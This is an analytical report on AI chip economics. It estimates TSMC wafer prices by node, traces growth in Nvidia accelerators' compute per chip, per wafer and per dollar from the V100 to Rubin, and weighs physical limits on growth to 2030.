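TSMC does not publish its prices, so every figure is an outside estimate. The best-known early ones come from Saif Khan and Alexander Mann at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000* reports their 2020 estimates of $9,346 for a 7 nm wafer and $16,988 for a 5 nm one. It also gives the cost of a large GPU die as $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm. Dividing the wafer prices by these costs gives 40 and 71 dies per wafer, so the comparison seems to be for the same circuit, which takes up less area at 5 nm. On these estimates, the move to 5 nm did not make transistors cheaper.

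Khan and Mann inferred the prices from TSMC's capital spending and assumed that depreciation, other costs and profit take the same share of revenue on every node. In *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, Jones (2020), who runs a company that sells its own cost models, argued that margins are lower on new nodes and that Khan and Mann's depreciation rate does not match TSMC's accounts. He concluded that their price was too high at 5 nm and too low at 90 nm, but gave no corrected figures.

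Epoch AI now estimates that a 5 nm wafer costs $16,000 to $19,000, close to CSET's 2020 figure. TSMC may have raised its prices since then, so the match does not show that CSET's figure was right at the time.

Estimates of the 3 nm wafer price vary more. DIGITIMES reported a price above $20,000 in 2022, Notebookcheck cites an estimate of about $18,000 by the analyst Ben Bajarin, and TrendForce cites supply-chain sources who claim $25,000 to $27,000. A rough check against TSMC's revenue favours the lower estimates, at least for 2025. The company earned $25.6 billion from 3 nm wafers that year, and SemiAnalysis estimates that it shipped about 1.19 million of them, which implies an average price of about $21,600.

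Most reports put the price of a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000. The News International's *TSMC, Apple eye 1.4nm chips as costs surge ahead of 2028* takes that figure from DIGITIMES, and Tom's Hardware's *Memory chips are now more expensive than compute chips* cites an analyst who got it from media leaks, so the reports may share an origin. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC 1,4 nm* reports a rumour that the price is €28,500 (roughly $33,000) after a 10% increase.

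| Node | Price per 300 mm wafer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | CSET, 2020 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | CSET, 2020 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | CSET, 2020 |
| 5 nm | $17,500 ($16,000–19,000) | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| 4 nm | $18,500 ($16,000–20,000) | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| 3 nm | $20,000 ($17,000–22,000) | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| 2 nm | about $30,000 | The News International, October 2026 |
| 1.4 nm | about $45,000 (forecast) | The News International, October 2026 |

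The 1.4 nm price is the least certain because production is not due until 2028. TecnoAndroid reports a rumoured price of only about €30,000 but suspects that the number is wrong.

### Why newer wafers cost more

Each new node needs more production steps, such as the extra layers of extreme ultraviolet lithography at 3 nm, and more expensive machines. The foundry recovers their cost through the wafer price. TSMC writes off equipment over five years and buildings over ten, according to Jones, so a new node carries heavy depreciation. Once the equipment is written off, the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half. Foundries pass only part of that saving on to customers, so the price gap between old and new nodes is smaller than the cost gap.

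TSMC is also raising prices on nodes already in production. TrendForce (2025) reported average increases of 3 to 5% for 2026 on nodes of 5 nm and below, the first of four planned yearly rises. CNA's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10% in 2027* gives a range of 5 to 10% for 2027 and attributes the increase to the cost of materials, equipment and overseas plants. Sims's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* reports that customers who order more than they originally forecast may pay a further 10 to 15%.

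The latest reports predict larger price increases. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) says that chip designers have been told to expect increases of 10% to more than 20% across the foundry industry. But the forecast it cites shows the steepest increases for older 200 mm wafers, so the top of the range probably does not apply to AI chips.

Weak competition makes it easier for TSMC to impose these increases. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced capacity at about 90%. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* says that Intel offers no competition at 3 to 5 nm and Samsung only a little. Shilov's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (2026) reports that Rapidus, a newcomer, plans to charge about $20,000 for a 2 nm-class wafer in 2027, a third less than TSMC's reported price. But Rapidus may accept losses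 to win its first customers, so the difference is weak evidence of TSMC's markup.

TSMC has probably not used all of its market power. Sims writes that memory makers have raised their prices fivefold since 2025, while TSMC has kept its own fairly steady. TSMC calls its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic".

### Peak FLOP/s per wafer dollar

Dividing compute per wafer by the wafer's price gives

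**FLOP/s per wafer dollar = gross dies × yield × FLOP/s per die ÷ wafer price**

The table first counts every complete die and then assumes a yield of 72%, the lower of the two earlier estimates for an H100-sized die at a defect density of 0.1.

| Chip | Wafer price | 16-bit peak per wafer, quadrillion FLOP/s | Trillion FLOP/s per wafer dollar, gross dies | The same at 72% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
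| V100 | $3,984 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| A100 | $9,346 | 19.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| H100 | $17,500 | 63 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| B200 | $18,500 | 67–73 | 3.6–3.9 | 2.6–2.8 |
| Rubin | $20,000 | 130 | 6.5 | 4.7 |

From the V100 to the B200, compute per wafer rose 8.5 to 9.2 times, but compute per wafer dollar rose only 1.8 to 2.0 times. Over a little more than seven years, that is annual growth of about 35% per wafer and 9% per wafer dollar. The move from 12 to 7 nm produced almost no gain per dollar, because an A100 wafer had 2.5 times the computing power of a V100 wafer at 2.3 times the price. Most of the gain per dollar came with the H100, whose faster clock and wider tensor cores raised performance proportionally more than the move to 5 nm raised the wafer price.

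Assuming the same yield for every chip lowers all the figures by the same proportion and leaves the growth unchanged. If V100 wafers yielded 85% and B200 wafers 72%, the gain would fall to about 1.6 times. If the V100 yield were 52% instead, the gain would be about 2.6 times.

The price of the V100's wafer matters more. Bajarin puts a 28 nm wafer at $5,000, while HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* quotes a price series that puts it at $3,000. If CSET's 12 nm price is too low by the same proportion, the gain from the V100 to the B200 is about threefold. CSET's prices are also in 2020 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so adjusting for inflation would raise the basic estimate from 1.9 to about 2.4. With any one of these corrections, the gain per dollar is still far below the ninefold gain per wafer.

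Rubin could break the pattern. At $20,000 per wafer, it provides about 1.7 times as much 16-bit compute per wafer dollar as the B200, because its 3 nm wafer has almost twice the computing power and costs only 8% more. At $26,000, the middle of the range in the supply-chain claim, the ratio falls to about 1.3.

### Performance per dollar for the buyer

Most buyers pay for finished chips. In August 2026, Epoch AI published a study of how much performance they got for their money between 2023 and 2025. It covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, the study divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the total amount spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars:

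performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units) ÷ Σ (price × units)

In the average, each chip's performance per dollar is weighted by its share of the quarter's spending. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66% a year. But performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to H100s and H200s at prices that changed little. It then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Blackwell. By the last quarter of 2025, the GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79% of spending.

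A chip normally has the same TPP at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The GB300 is an exception because it has additional 4-bit units, which raise its TPP from about 40,000 at 8 or 16 bits to 60,000 at 4 bits. Epoch AI's price and performance figures for the GB300 fit the higher number.

| Last quarter of 2025 | Share of spending | Performance per dollar by TPP (H100 = 1) | The same at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
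| GB300 | 53% | 2.33 | 1.55 |
| GB200 | 26% | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| TPU v6e | 3% | 5.88 | 5.88 |
| Trainium2 | 2% | 4.38 | about 4.4 |
| H100 and H200 | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Other chips | 15% | 2.42 | about 2.4 |
| All chips | 100% | 2.33 | 1.91 |

At 16 bits, a GB300 buyer gets about 12% less computing power per dollar than a GB200 buyer. Refitting the trend from Epoch AI's quarterly table with the GB300 at its 16-bit score lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year, and growth since mid-2024 from roughly 100% to about 65% a year. In the last quarter of 2025, average 16-bit computing power per dollar did not grow.

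The lower rate matches an older trend. In an earlier study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar had doubled every 2.5 years. For the 26 models common in machine learning, it had doubled every 2.1 years, which is also about 40% a year. The close match is partly luck, because the study counted each GPU model once regardless of sales, and its interval for machine-learning GPUs runs from 1.5 to 3.1 years. Still, there is little sign that FLOP/s per dollar has grown much faster since 2023 when the number format is held fixed.

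Neither rate measures how fast a cap on chips would loosen, because performance per dollar also depends on who sells the chip. In the study, a TPU v6e provides 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, even though its peak speed is 7% lower, largely because Google does not pay Nvidia's margin. If spending moved from H100s to TPUs, average performance per dollar would jump without any improvement in hardware.

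The study is also limited because it uses one representative price per chip, with yearly changes only for the H100 and H200, and measures peak rather than usable speed. For training, IFP estimates that Hopper chips achieve about 70% of Blackwell's price-performance, so Blackwell's advantage is only about 1.4 times. The advantage is probably much larger for AI agents, because a GB300 does eight times the work of an H200 on Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index and costs about 1.6 times as much in the price study.

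### What a chip's price pays for

From the H100 to the GB200, compute per dollar spent on wafers rose by less than 20%, but buyers got 76% more performance per dollar. They paid about 1.4 times as much for a chip with 2.5 times the peak speed. Nvidia could offer that price even though the GB200 needs twice as much silicon, because silicon is a small part of what a chip costs to make and a much smaller part of its price.

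| | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies, at 72% yield | about $380 | about $830 |
| All components | about $3,500 | about $6,400 |
| Price | about $26,000 | $30,000–40,000 |

Most of the manufacturing cost is memory. Epoch AI estimates how component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips divides up:

| Share of component cost | First quarter of 2024 | Last quarter of 2025 | Range for late 2025 |
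|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% | 60–67% |
| Compute dies | 14% | 13% | 10–16% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% | 11–19% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% | 8–10% |

Total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Newer chips carry much more memory than older ones.

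The industry totals lead to the same conclusion. According to the price study, buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025. According to the component estimates, the logic wafers cost $7 billion, or under 4% of that. The percentage is approximate because the two datasets cover slightly different chips and the component figures include chips that were still in stock.

The rest of the price also covers Nvidia's chip design and software costs, so it is not all profit. Epoch AI's component costs exclude servers, networks, cooling and buildings, so wafers are an even smaller share of the cost of a data centre.

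### Whether dearer wafers slow growth

If the B200's wafers still cost as much as the V100's, its two dies would cost about $180 instead of $830. If Nvidia cut the price by that $650 saving, the B200 would be about 2% cheaper. If Nvidia instead kept the same percentage markup, the price would fall by about 10%, and performance per dollar would be 11% higher. So even in the second case, seven years of rising wafer prices slowed growth in performance per dollar by only about 1.5% a year.

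Future increases in wafer prices should not matter much more than past ones. A 20% rise would add about $165 to the cost of a B200. A chip with two dies of Rubin's size would cost about $425 more to make on a $30,000 wafer than on a $20,000 one. By comparison, if memory makes up its average share of a B200's cost, a 20% rise in memory prices would add about $800.

Nvidia could pay several times today's wafer price and still make a profit on B200s. One wafer provides the dies for about 22 of these chips, which sell for $660,000 to $880,000 in total. The wafer costs $18,500, and the memory, packaging and other parts for those 22 chips cost about $120,000.

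Wafer supply had become the main bottleneck by 2026, and it is a more serious constraint than wafer prices. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) explains that chipmakers are slow to add capacity because factories are expensive, take years to build and can stand idle if demand falls. When supply is fixed in the short run, a higher price mainly changes who gets the wafers. TechSpot reports that some Taiwanese designers are prepared to drop cheap chips and use their wafers for more valuable ones, such as advanced custom processors. That would increase the supply of AI chips.

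Higher prices could also speed up growth later by paying for new factories, which is one of TSMC's reported reasons for the increases. The effect would be slow, and TSMC could keep part of the money as profit.

Memory prices are more likely than wafer prices to hold back computing power per dollar. Kurnal Insights calculated that recent DRAM, the type of memory in HBM stacks, sells for $0.65 per square millimetre of silicon, compared with $0.42 for a wafer made with TSMC's 2 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware. The comparison is rough because it compares the spot price of finished memory with the price of an uncut logic wafer, and most memory sells under contracts whose prices are not public. But memory already accounts for almost two-thirds of component costs, so an increase in memory prices raises the cost of a chip about five times as much as the same percentage increase in wafer prices.

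## Measured growth rates, 2017 to 2026

From the V100 to Rubin, the peak dense 16-bit performance of Nvidia's flagship grew 32-fold per chip and about 16-fold per wafer. That averages 47% a year per chip and 36% a year per wafer over nine years. Growth per chip was fairly steady, but growth per wafer nearly stopped between the H100 and the B200 before resuming with Rubin. Published estimates of growth per chip range from about 20 to 60% a year, mostly because they measure different things.

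### Five chips on one scale

The per-wafer figures below assume that every chip has a die yield of 72%.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 SXM | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First volume shipments | Q3 2017 | Q2 2020 | Q4 2022 | Q4 2024 | Q3 2026 |
| 16-bit peak per chip, trillion FLOP/s | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| 16-bit peak per compute die | 125 | 312 | 989 | 1,125 | 2,000 |
| 16-bit peak per wafer, quadrillion FLOP/s | 5.7 | 14 | 45 | 48–52 | 93 |
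| 8-bit peak per chip, trillion operations/s | 62 | 624 | 1,979 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| 8-bit peak per compute die | 62 | 624 | 1,979 | 2,250 | 8,750 |
| 8-bit peak per wafer, quadrillion operations/s | 2.8 | 28 | 90 | 97–105 | 408 |

The later dates come from sales data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022, less than 3% of the AI chips it sold that quarter, and 32,000 in the fourth. It estimates that Nvidia sold about 200,000 B200s in that chip's first quarter. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI, so Rubin's first volume shipments date from August. The V100 and A100 dates come from Nvidia's launch schedule and could be off by a quarter. Moving the V100's date by a quarter changes the nine-year growth rate per chip by less than two percentage points.

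For a gain of G over t years, yearly growth is G^(1/t) − 1.

| | Years | 16-bit, per chip | 16-bit, per wafer | 8-bit, per chip | 8-bit, per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 2.75 | 39% | 39% | not comparable | not comparable |
| A100 to H100 | 2.5 | 59% | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| H100 to B200 | 2 | 51% | 3–8% | 51% | 3–8% |
| B200 to Rubin | 1.75 | 39% | 39–46% | 117% | 117–128% |
| V100 to B200 | 7.25 | 49% | 34–36% | not comparable | not comparable |
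| V100 to Rubin | 9 | 47% | 36% | not comparable | not comparable |
| A100 to Rubin | 6.25 | 50% | 35% | 70% | 54% |

The second compute die accounts for nearly all of the difference between 47% and 36% annual growth. Doubling the dies per chip over nine years adds 8% a year, and 1.36 × 1.08 = 1.47.

Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of peak performance uses all five chips, not just the first and last. The fit gives growth of 49% a year per chip, with a 90% interval of 44 to 53%, and 36% a year per wafer, with an interval of 26 to 47%. The wafer interval is more than twice as wide because the points lie further from the line. The computing power of an H100 wafer is 43% above the wafer trend, while no chip is more than about 12% from the chip trend. Both intervals reflect only this scatter and leave out errors in die area and yield, which affect only the wafer figures.

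Using the GB200's 2,500 trillion FLOP/s instead of the B200's 2,250 trillion raises growth per chip from the H100 to Blackwell to 59% a year and lowers growth from Blackwell to Rubin to 31% a year. The nine-year rate stays the same.

### Why published rates differ

| Estimate | Yearly growth per chip | Sample and period | Number format | Which chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's database introduction | about 20% | over 100 accelerators, deep learning era | not stated | average chip released |
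| Epoch AI (2023) | 35% | 45 accelerators, 2010–2023 | 32-bit | average chip used in machine learning |
| Rahman | 36% | Epoch AI's hardware database, deep learning era | 16-bit | average chip released |
| Pilz and colleagues | 60% | 57 leading supercomputers, 2019 to March 2025 | 16-bit | chips in the largest systems |
| Epoch AI's overview of AI chips | about 60% | since 2015 | not stated | not stated |
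| Nvidia flagships | 47% | 5 chips, 2017–2026 | 16-bit | best Nvidia chip |

*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found that performance grew 36% a year at 16 bits, with a similar trend at 32 bits. The underlying database covers chips used to train notable models, chips that large cloud companies rent out for machine learning, and others clearly built for it. Each chip model counts once, however many units its maker sold. Few chips had published 16-bit speeds before 2014, according to Epoch AI's 2023 study, so the 16-bit trend must depend mostly on later chips.

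Nvidia's flagships are better than the average accelerator, but a constant lead would not explain the gap between their 47% growth rate and Rahman's 36%. A chip line that is always three times as fast as the average grows at the same rate as the average. It grows faster only if its lead keeps widening. In the 2023 study, machine-learning accelerators were faster than GPUs in general but improved at nearly the same rate.

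Tensor cores are a better explanation. Rahman lists them among the "additional improvements" on top of the basic trend, which suggests that the 36% excludes much of their effect. From the V100 to the H100, performance grew 32% a year in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, slightly below Rahman's rate, and 48% a year in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. So Nvidia's flagships do not seem to have improved faster than other accelerators in ordinary arithmetic, and most of the extra growth came from widening the tensor cores.

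The figure of about 20% a year comes from Epoch AI's introduction to its hardware database. It measures growth in the "raw number of operations per second" and excludes further gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. It is lower than Epoch's other estimates for ordinary arithmetic, including a later 32-bit figure of 28% that Pilz and colleagues cite. The introduction gives no number format that would explain the difference. The 20% figure is a poor guide to a cap on AI chips because those chips do most of their work on tensor cores.

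Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that 16-bit performance per chip grew 1.6-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 1.7) in systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The number of chips per system grew at the same rate, so total performance rose 2.5-fold a year. They also cite 16-bit growth of 1.38-fold a year (interval 1.28 to 1.48) for AI chips in general, and suggest that their own rate is higher because leading systems use leading chips.

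That explanation has the same problem as before, and the timing of purchases probably matters more. From 2019 to 2021, up to four years after its launch, the V100 still made up over 90% of installed performance in the data. The H100 passed 50% by July 2024, less than two years after its first volume shipments. Buyers therefore moved from the V100 to the H100 in less time than the gap between the two launches, which makes the growth rate for installed chips higher than the rate for new ones.

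The endpoints of the same dataset give a lower rate, 40% a year. The leading system in January 2019, Summit, had 27,648 V100s. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 H100s and H200s, which have the same peak performance. Performance per chip rose 7.9-fold between the two systems, over a little more than six years. The fitted rate of 60% also depends on the chips in the rest of the top ten.

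Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, also gives a growth rate of roughly 1.6 times a year, for "raw machine learning performance" since 2015. Because that period starts before the V100, it includes the introduction of tensor cores, which multiplied 16-bit speed by about six. The rate may also include a change of number format, since the overview lists reduced precision among the main sources of progress. Together, the two effects can be large. Measured by TPP, as in Epoch AI's price study, Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100, which is growth of 80% a year over nine years. That growth includes the gains from both the first tensor cores and the GB300's additional 4-bit units.

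### The average chip bought

None of these estimates weights chips by sales. Dividing the total computing power of the chips Nvidia sold each year by their number gives the average computing power per chip, in H100-equivalents. The figures for 2022 to 2024 are calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly table, and the 2025 figure from its estimate of about 4.5 million chips with the combined computing power of roughly 9 million H100s.

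| Year | Average Nvidia AI chip sold (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 0.85 |
| 2024 | 0.85 |
| 2025 | about 2.0 |

From 2022 to 2025 this average grew by about 80% a year, much faster than the best chip improved. The choice of number format doesn't explain the difference, because 8-bit and 16-bit comparisons give the same ratios for all these chips. The average grew faster because buyers took up new models more quickly. Most of the Nvidia AI chips sold in 2022 were A100s, which were already two years old, while most of those sold in 2025 were Blackwells in their first year on the market. The average cannot outgrow the best chip for long, because the delay in adopting new models cannot fall below zero.

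The average did not grow in 2024, because a quarter of the chips Nvidia sold that year were H20s, which it designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The H20's peak performance is only 15% of the H100's. Without the H20s, the 2024 average would have been about 1.1.

Including other designers lowers the average. In the last quarter of 2023, it was 0.96 for Nvidia's chips alone and 0.61 with Google's included, because Google was then buying many TPU v5es, small chips that each count as a fifth of an H100. An average over all designers is hard to track over time because Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. The quarterly counts are also uncertain, with most 90% intervals extending a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. The average is less uncertain than the counts because an error that affects all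 of Nvidia's models equally cancels out.

Under a cap on the number of chips, Nvidia would have little reason to use its quota on H20s or last year's model. Average compute per chip would soon move close to that of the best chip and then grow at the same rate. The flagship series is therefore the better guide to growth in the later years of a cap, while sales data show how far the average is below the best chip at the start.

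### How much the choices matter

| Change to the V100–Rubin calculation | 16-bit, per chip | 16-bit, per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 36% |
| Date chips by announcement | 49% | 38% |
| Start with the A100 | 50% | 35% |
| Start with the H100 | 45% | 21% |
| Start with the P100 | about 68% | about 52% |
| Measure the V100 at 16 bits and Rubin at 8 | 73% | 61% |
| Let yield fall from 85 to 52% | 47% | 29% |
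| Let yield rise from 52 to 85% | 47% | 44% |

Using announcement dates instead of shipping dates hardly changes the nine-year growth rate, because Nvidia announced both the V100 and Rubin several months before shipping them. But it can badly distort the rate from one chip to the next. Nvidia announced the H100 only 22 months after the A100, which would put growth between the two at almost 90% a year.

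The starting chip matters more. Starting with the V100 or the A100 gives similar growth rates, but starting with the P100 adds about 20 percentage points to the per-chip growth rate. Most of that increase comes from the one-time step to tensor cores, so it should be counted in a study of past growth but not in a forecast.

Switching number formats within the series has a similar effect. Epoch AI believes that 8-bit formats are now widely used for inference and for training at the major laboratories, so a developer who moved from 16-bit work on a V100 to 8-bit work on Rubin gets 140 times the peak speed, with the format change accounting for a factor of 4.4. In past cycles, according to Epoch AI, new formats took three to four years to come into wide use, so these gains appear on data sheets before most developers use them.

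Pilz and colleagues also had to choose which number format to compare. Using the fastest format on each chip would have made systems from the early 2020s that supported 8-bit arithmetic look more powerful than they were in practice, since 8-bit training was not yet common. They chose 16 bits, which 92% of their systems support, and note that this misses the real gains from shorter numbers. The two methods gave mostly similar trends in their data. For Nvidia's flagships, 8-bit and 16-bit performance per chip both grew 55% a year from the A100 to the B200. Adding Rubin raises the 8-bit rate to 70% and lowers the 16-bit rate to 50%.

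Yield affects only the growth rate of compute per wafer. In the table's extreme cases, yield changes from 52% to 85% or the reverse, the range the salvage model gives for defect densities of 0.1 to 0.2 per cm². This raises or lowers the nine-year rate by about seven or eight percentage points. From one chip to the next, yield can matter more than the chip's design. If the yield had been 72% for the H100 and 85% for the B200, compute per wafer would have grown by 12 to 17% a year between them, instead of 3 to 8%. It would have fallen if the yields had been reversed.

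Assuming equal yields is about as reasonable for Rubin as for the A100 and H100, because Rubin came almost three years after TSMC's second 3 nm process entered production.

### A range for chips and a range for wafers

A defensible range for growth in peak 16-bit performance per chip is 40 to 60% a year, with a central estimate of just under 50%. The annual growth rates for all four steps between generations fall within this range, to within about a percentage point. So does every variant of the nine-year rate that starts after the first tensor cores and keeps the number format fixed. Performance per chip doubles every 1.7 years at the central rate, and every 1.5 to 2.1 years across the range.

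Compute per wafer grew by an estimated 35% a year, with a range of 20 to 45%. The low end is close to the rate from the H100 to Rubin, which includes the almost flat step to the B200. The high end is roughly what the nine-year rate would be if yields had improved substantially. Compute per wafer doubles in 2.3 years at the central rate, with a range of 1.9 to 3.8 years.

The 8-bit ranges are higher, at 55 to 80% a year per chip and 30 to 55% per wafer. Their upper halves depend on Rubin. If Rubin's successors keep its ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed, 8-bit growth will fall back to the 16-bit rate.

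The wafer range is less certain than the chip rate. Peak performance per chip is on the data sheet, but a wafer figure also requires the die's area, which Nvidia has not published exactly for Blackwell, and its yield, which Nvidia has never published. Growth per wafer is also more uneven because it depends on new process nodes and better circuit designs. The H100 brought both, while the B200 brought little of either. When the silicon improved slowly, Nvidia kept growth per chip near its usual rate by adding a second die. The past chip rate is well measured, but future growth could change abruptly with the number of dies in the next package.

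## Physical limits on growth after 2026

Computing power per wafer has grown by an average of 35% a year since 2017, but it will probably grow much more slowly up to 2030. Denser transistors supplied about three-quarters of the past growth on a logarithmic scale, and TSMC's next processes raise density far less than earlier ones did. Computing power per chip could keep growing at its past rate because packages have room for more dies, although Nvidia has reportedly cancelled one four-die design. Low and high assumptions about each source of growth give 6 to 28% a year per wafer and 26 to 91% a year per chip.

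### Transistor density

Rubin has about 210 million transistors per square millimetre, eight times as many as the V100, so density grew 26% a year. TSMC promises much smaller increases in density for the processes that follow.

| Process | Production | Compared with | Chip density | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2P | 2 nm family, from 2025 | N3E | 1.15 times | +18% | −36% |
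| A16 | second half of 2026 | N2P | up to 1.10 times | +8–10% | −15–20% |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | at least 1.2 times | up to +15% | up to −30% |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | 1.06 times | not stated | not stated |

Chip density refers to a whole chip with a mix of circuits. The A14 figure comes from a TSMC executive quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*, and the A13 figure comes from the 6% saving in area that TSMC (2026) announced in April. A16 moves the power wires to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. According to the VLSI Symposium (2026), TSMC's claim of up to 10% is based on an ARM processor core. A GPU may gain a different amount.

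Density rises by a factor of 1.38 (1.15 × 1.2) from N3E to A14, or about 7% a year. Rubin's process is a refinement of N3E. Nvidia's flagship chips have arrived two to three years after TSMC began volume production on their nodes, so an A14 accelerator is unlikely before 2030.

On-chip memory is one reason for the slowdown. Static memory (SRAM), the kind used for caches, stores each bit in a cell made of a small loop of transistors, usually six. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that TSMC's densest cell measured 0.021 µm² on both N5 and N3E, and TSMC's *Memory* lists the same size at 2 nm. Logic has kept shrinking partly because engineers found ways to use fewer fins per transistor, but the densest memory cells already used the minimum. Tiny transistors also vary at random, and a cell whose transistors match poorly can lose its bit.

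TSMC still fits 10% more memory per square millimetre at 2 nm than on the previous node. Lapedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that the gain came from reducing the circuits around the memory cells. The trade journalist Lammers gives densities of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre for N2, the 2 nm node, and 32 for N5, an improvement of 19% in about five years.

Memory that does not shrink takes up a growing share of the die as the logic around it shrinks. In an example from WikiChip Fuse, a chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM, shrinks from 56 to 44 mm² when it moves from N5 to N3. The memory takes up 12.6 mm² in both versions, so its share of the area rises from 22.5% to nearly 30%. The logic becomes 1.38 times as dense, but the chip as a whole becomes only 1.27 times as dense. This affects designs that keep most of their data on the die more than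 it affects Nvidia's GPUs.

### Die size and high-NA lithography

Rubin's compute dies are around 800 mm² each, so the reticle limit of 858 mm² leaves room for about 7% more area. The next generation of lithography machines, called high-NA, lowers this limit. Their numerical aperture is 0.55 instead of 0.33, which reduces the smallest pitch they can print in one exposure from about 20 to 12 nm. But their optics shrink the mask's pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, instead of fourfold in both. If masks stay the same size, the exposed field is therefore only 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm², according to *OPC and modeling solution to support 0.55NA EUV stitching* (2024).

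A GPU die of today's size would need two exposures that meet at a seam. Intel and ASML, which makes the machines, claim that this stitching carries no penalty. SemiAnalysis is unsure whether chip designers will accept stitched dies, and expects restrictions on the circuits near the seam.

Designers could also use two smaller dies, which waste less area at the wafer's edge and have higher yields. The half-size field therefore limits computing power per die much more than per wafer.

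High-NA lithography will have little effect on AI accelerators before 2030. Intel already uses it for some layers of a laptop processor, but TSMC plans to start volume production with it in 2030, according to ASML (2026). The two companies want to double the width of the masks from 6 to 12 inches, which would remove the need for stitching, and aim to have the larger masks ready for production by 2033. ASML's technology chief expects the larger masks to raise the machines' productivity by 40%, TechSpot reports.

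### Shorter numbers and more specialised circuits

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and a 2-bit number only four. If developers found a way to work with 2 bits, peak speed might double once more, and the format could then shrink only to a single bit. These smaller formats would not raise peak speed at 16 bits.

More specialised circuits could raise performance per transistor, but at 16 bits it has not risen in recent chips. The H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 12,400 FLOP/s per transistor, the B200 10,800 and Rubin 11,900. All the growth in 16-bit performance since 2022 has therefore come from adding transistors. Peak 8-bit performance per transistor, however, doubled from the H100 to Rubin.

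Chips may still be able to do more arithmetic per transistor. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculated that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. They assumed that at least a third of these, or about 49,000, serve 16-bit arithmetic. A bare 16-bit multiplier would need only about 4,800, a tenth of that number. Much of the difference is circuitry that a working chip needs, such as schedulers and caches. Google's TPU v6e, a more specialised design, provides only about as much compute per wafer as the H100.

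Custom memory offers a smaller but more definite gain. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 16% of Rubin's die area serves its HBM. The chip designer Marvell claims that its custom HBM can reduce this area by about 60% by moving circuits to the die at the base of each memory stack. That would free nearly 10% of the GPU die, leaving about 11% more area for everything else. Nvidia plans to use custom HBM in Feynman. The base dies also come from logic wafers, so part of the gain comes only from moving circuits from one logic wafer to another.

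### Larger packages

TSMC's packaging plans are far more ambitious than its plans for transistors.

| Package size, reticles | Planned production | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | already in production | up to 12 HBM stacks |
| 9.5 | 2027 | 12 or more HBM stacks |
| 14 | 2028 | about 10 large compute dies, 20 HBM stacks |
| over 14 | 2029 | up to 24 stacked compute dies, 24 HBM stacks |
| 40 (SoW-X) | 2029 | a system about half the area of a wafer |

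TSMC expects a 2029 package to have 48 times as many compute transistors as a hypothetical 2024 package with two 7 nm dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. The 2029 package would have 12 times as many dies, with 4 times the transistor density. Nvidia was already using a 5 nm-class process in 2024, with about twice the density of 7 nm, so the increase over Blackwell would be about 24-fold if the dies were equally large.

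Stacking two compute dies can also overheat the lower one and make it hard to get enough power to the upper one, so many designs use the lower die only for cache, according to Tom's Hardware. This design would halve the increase to about 12-fold.

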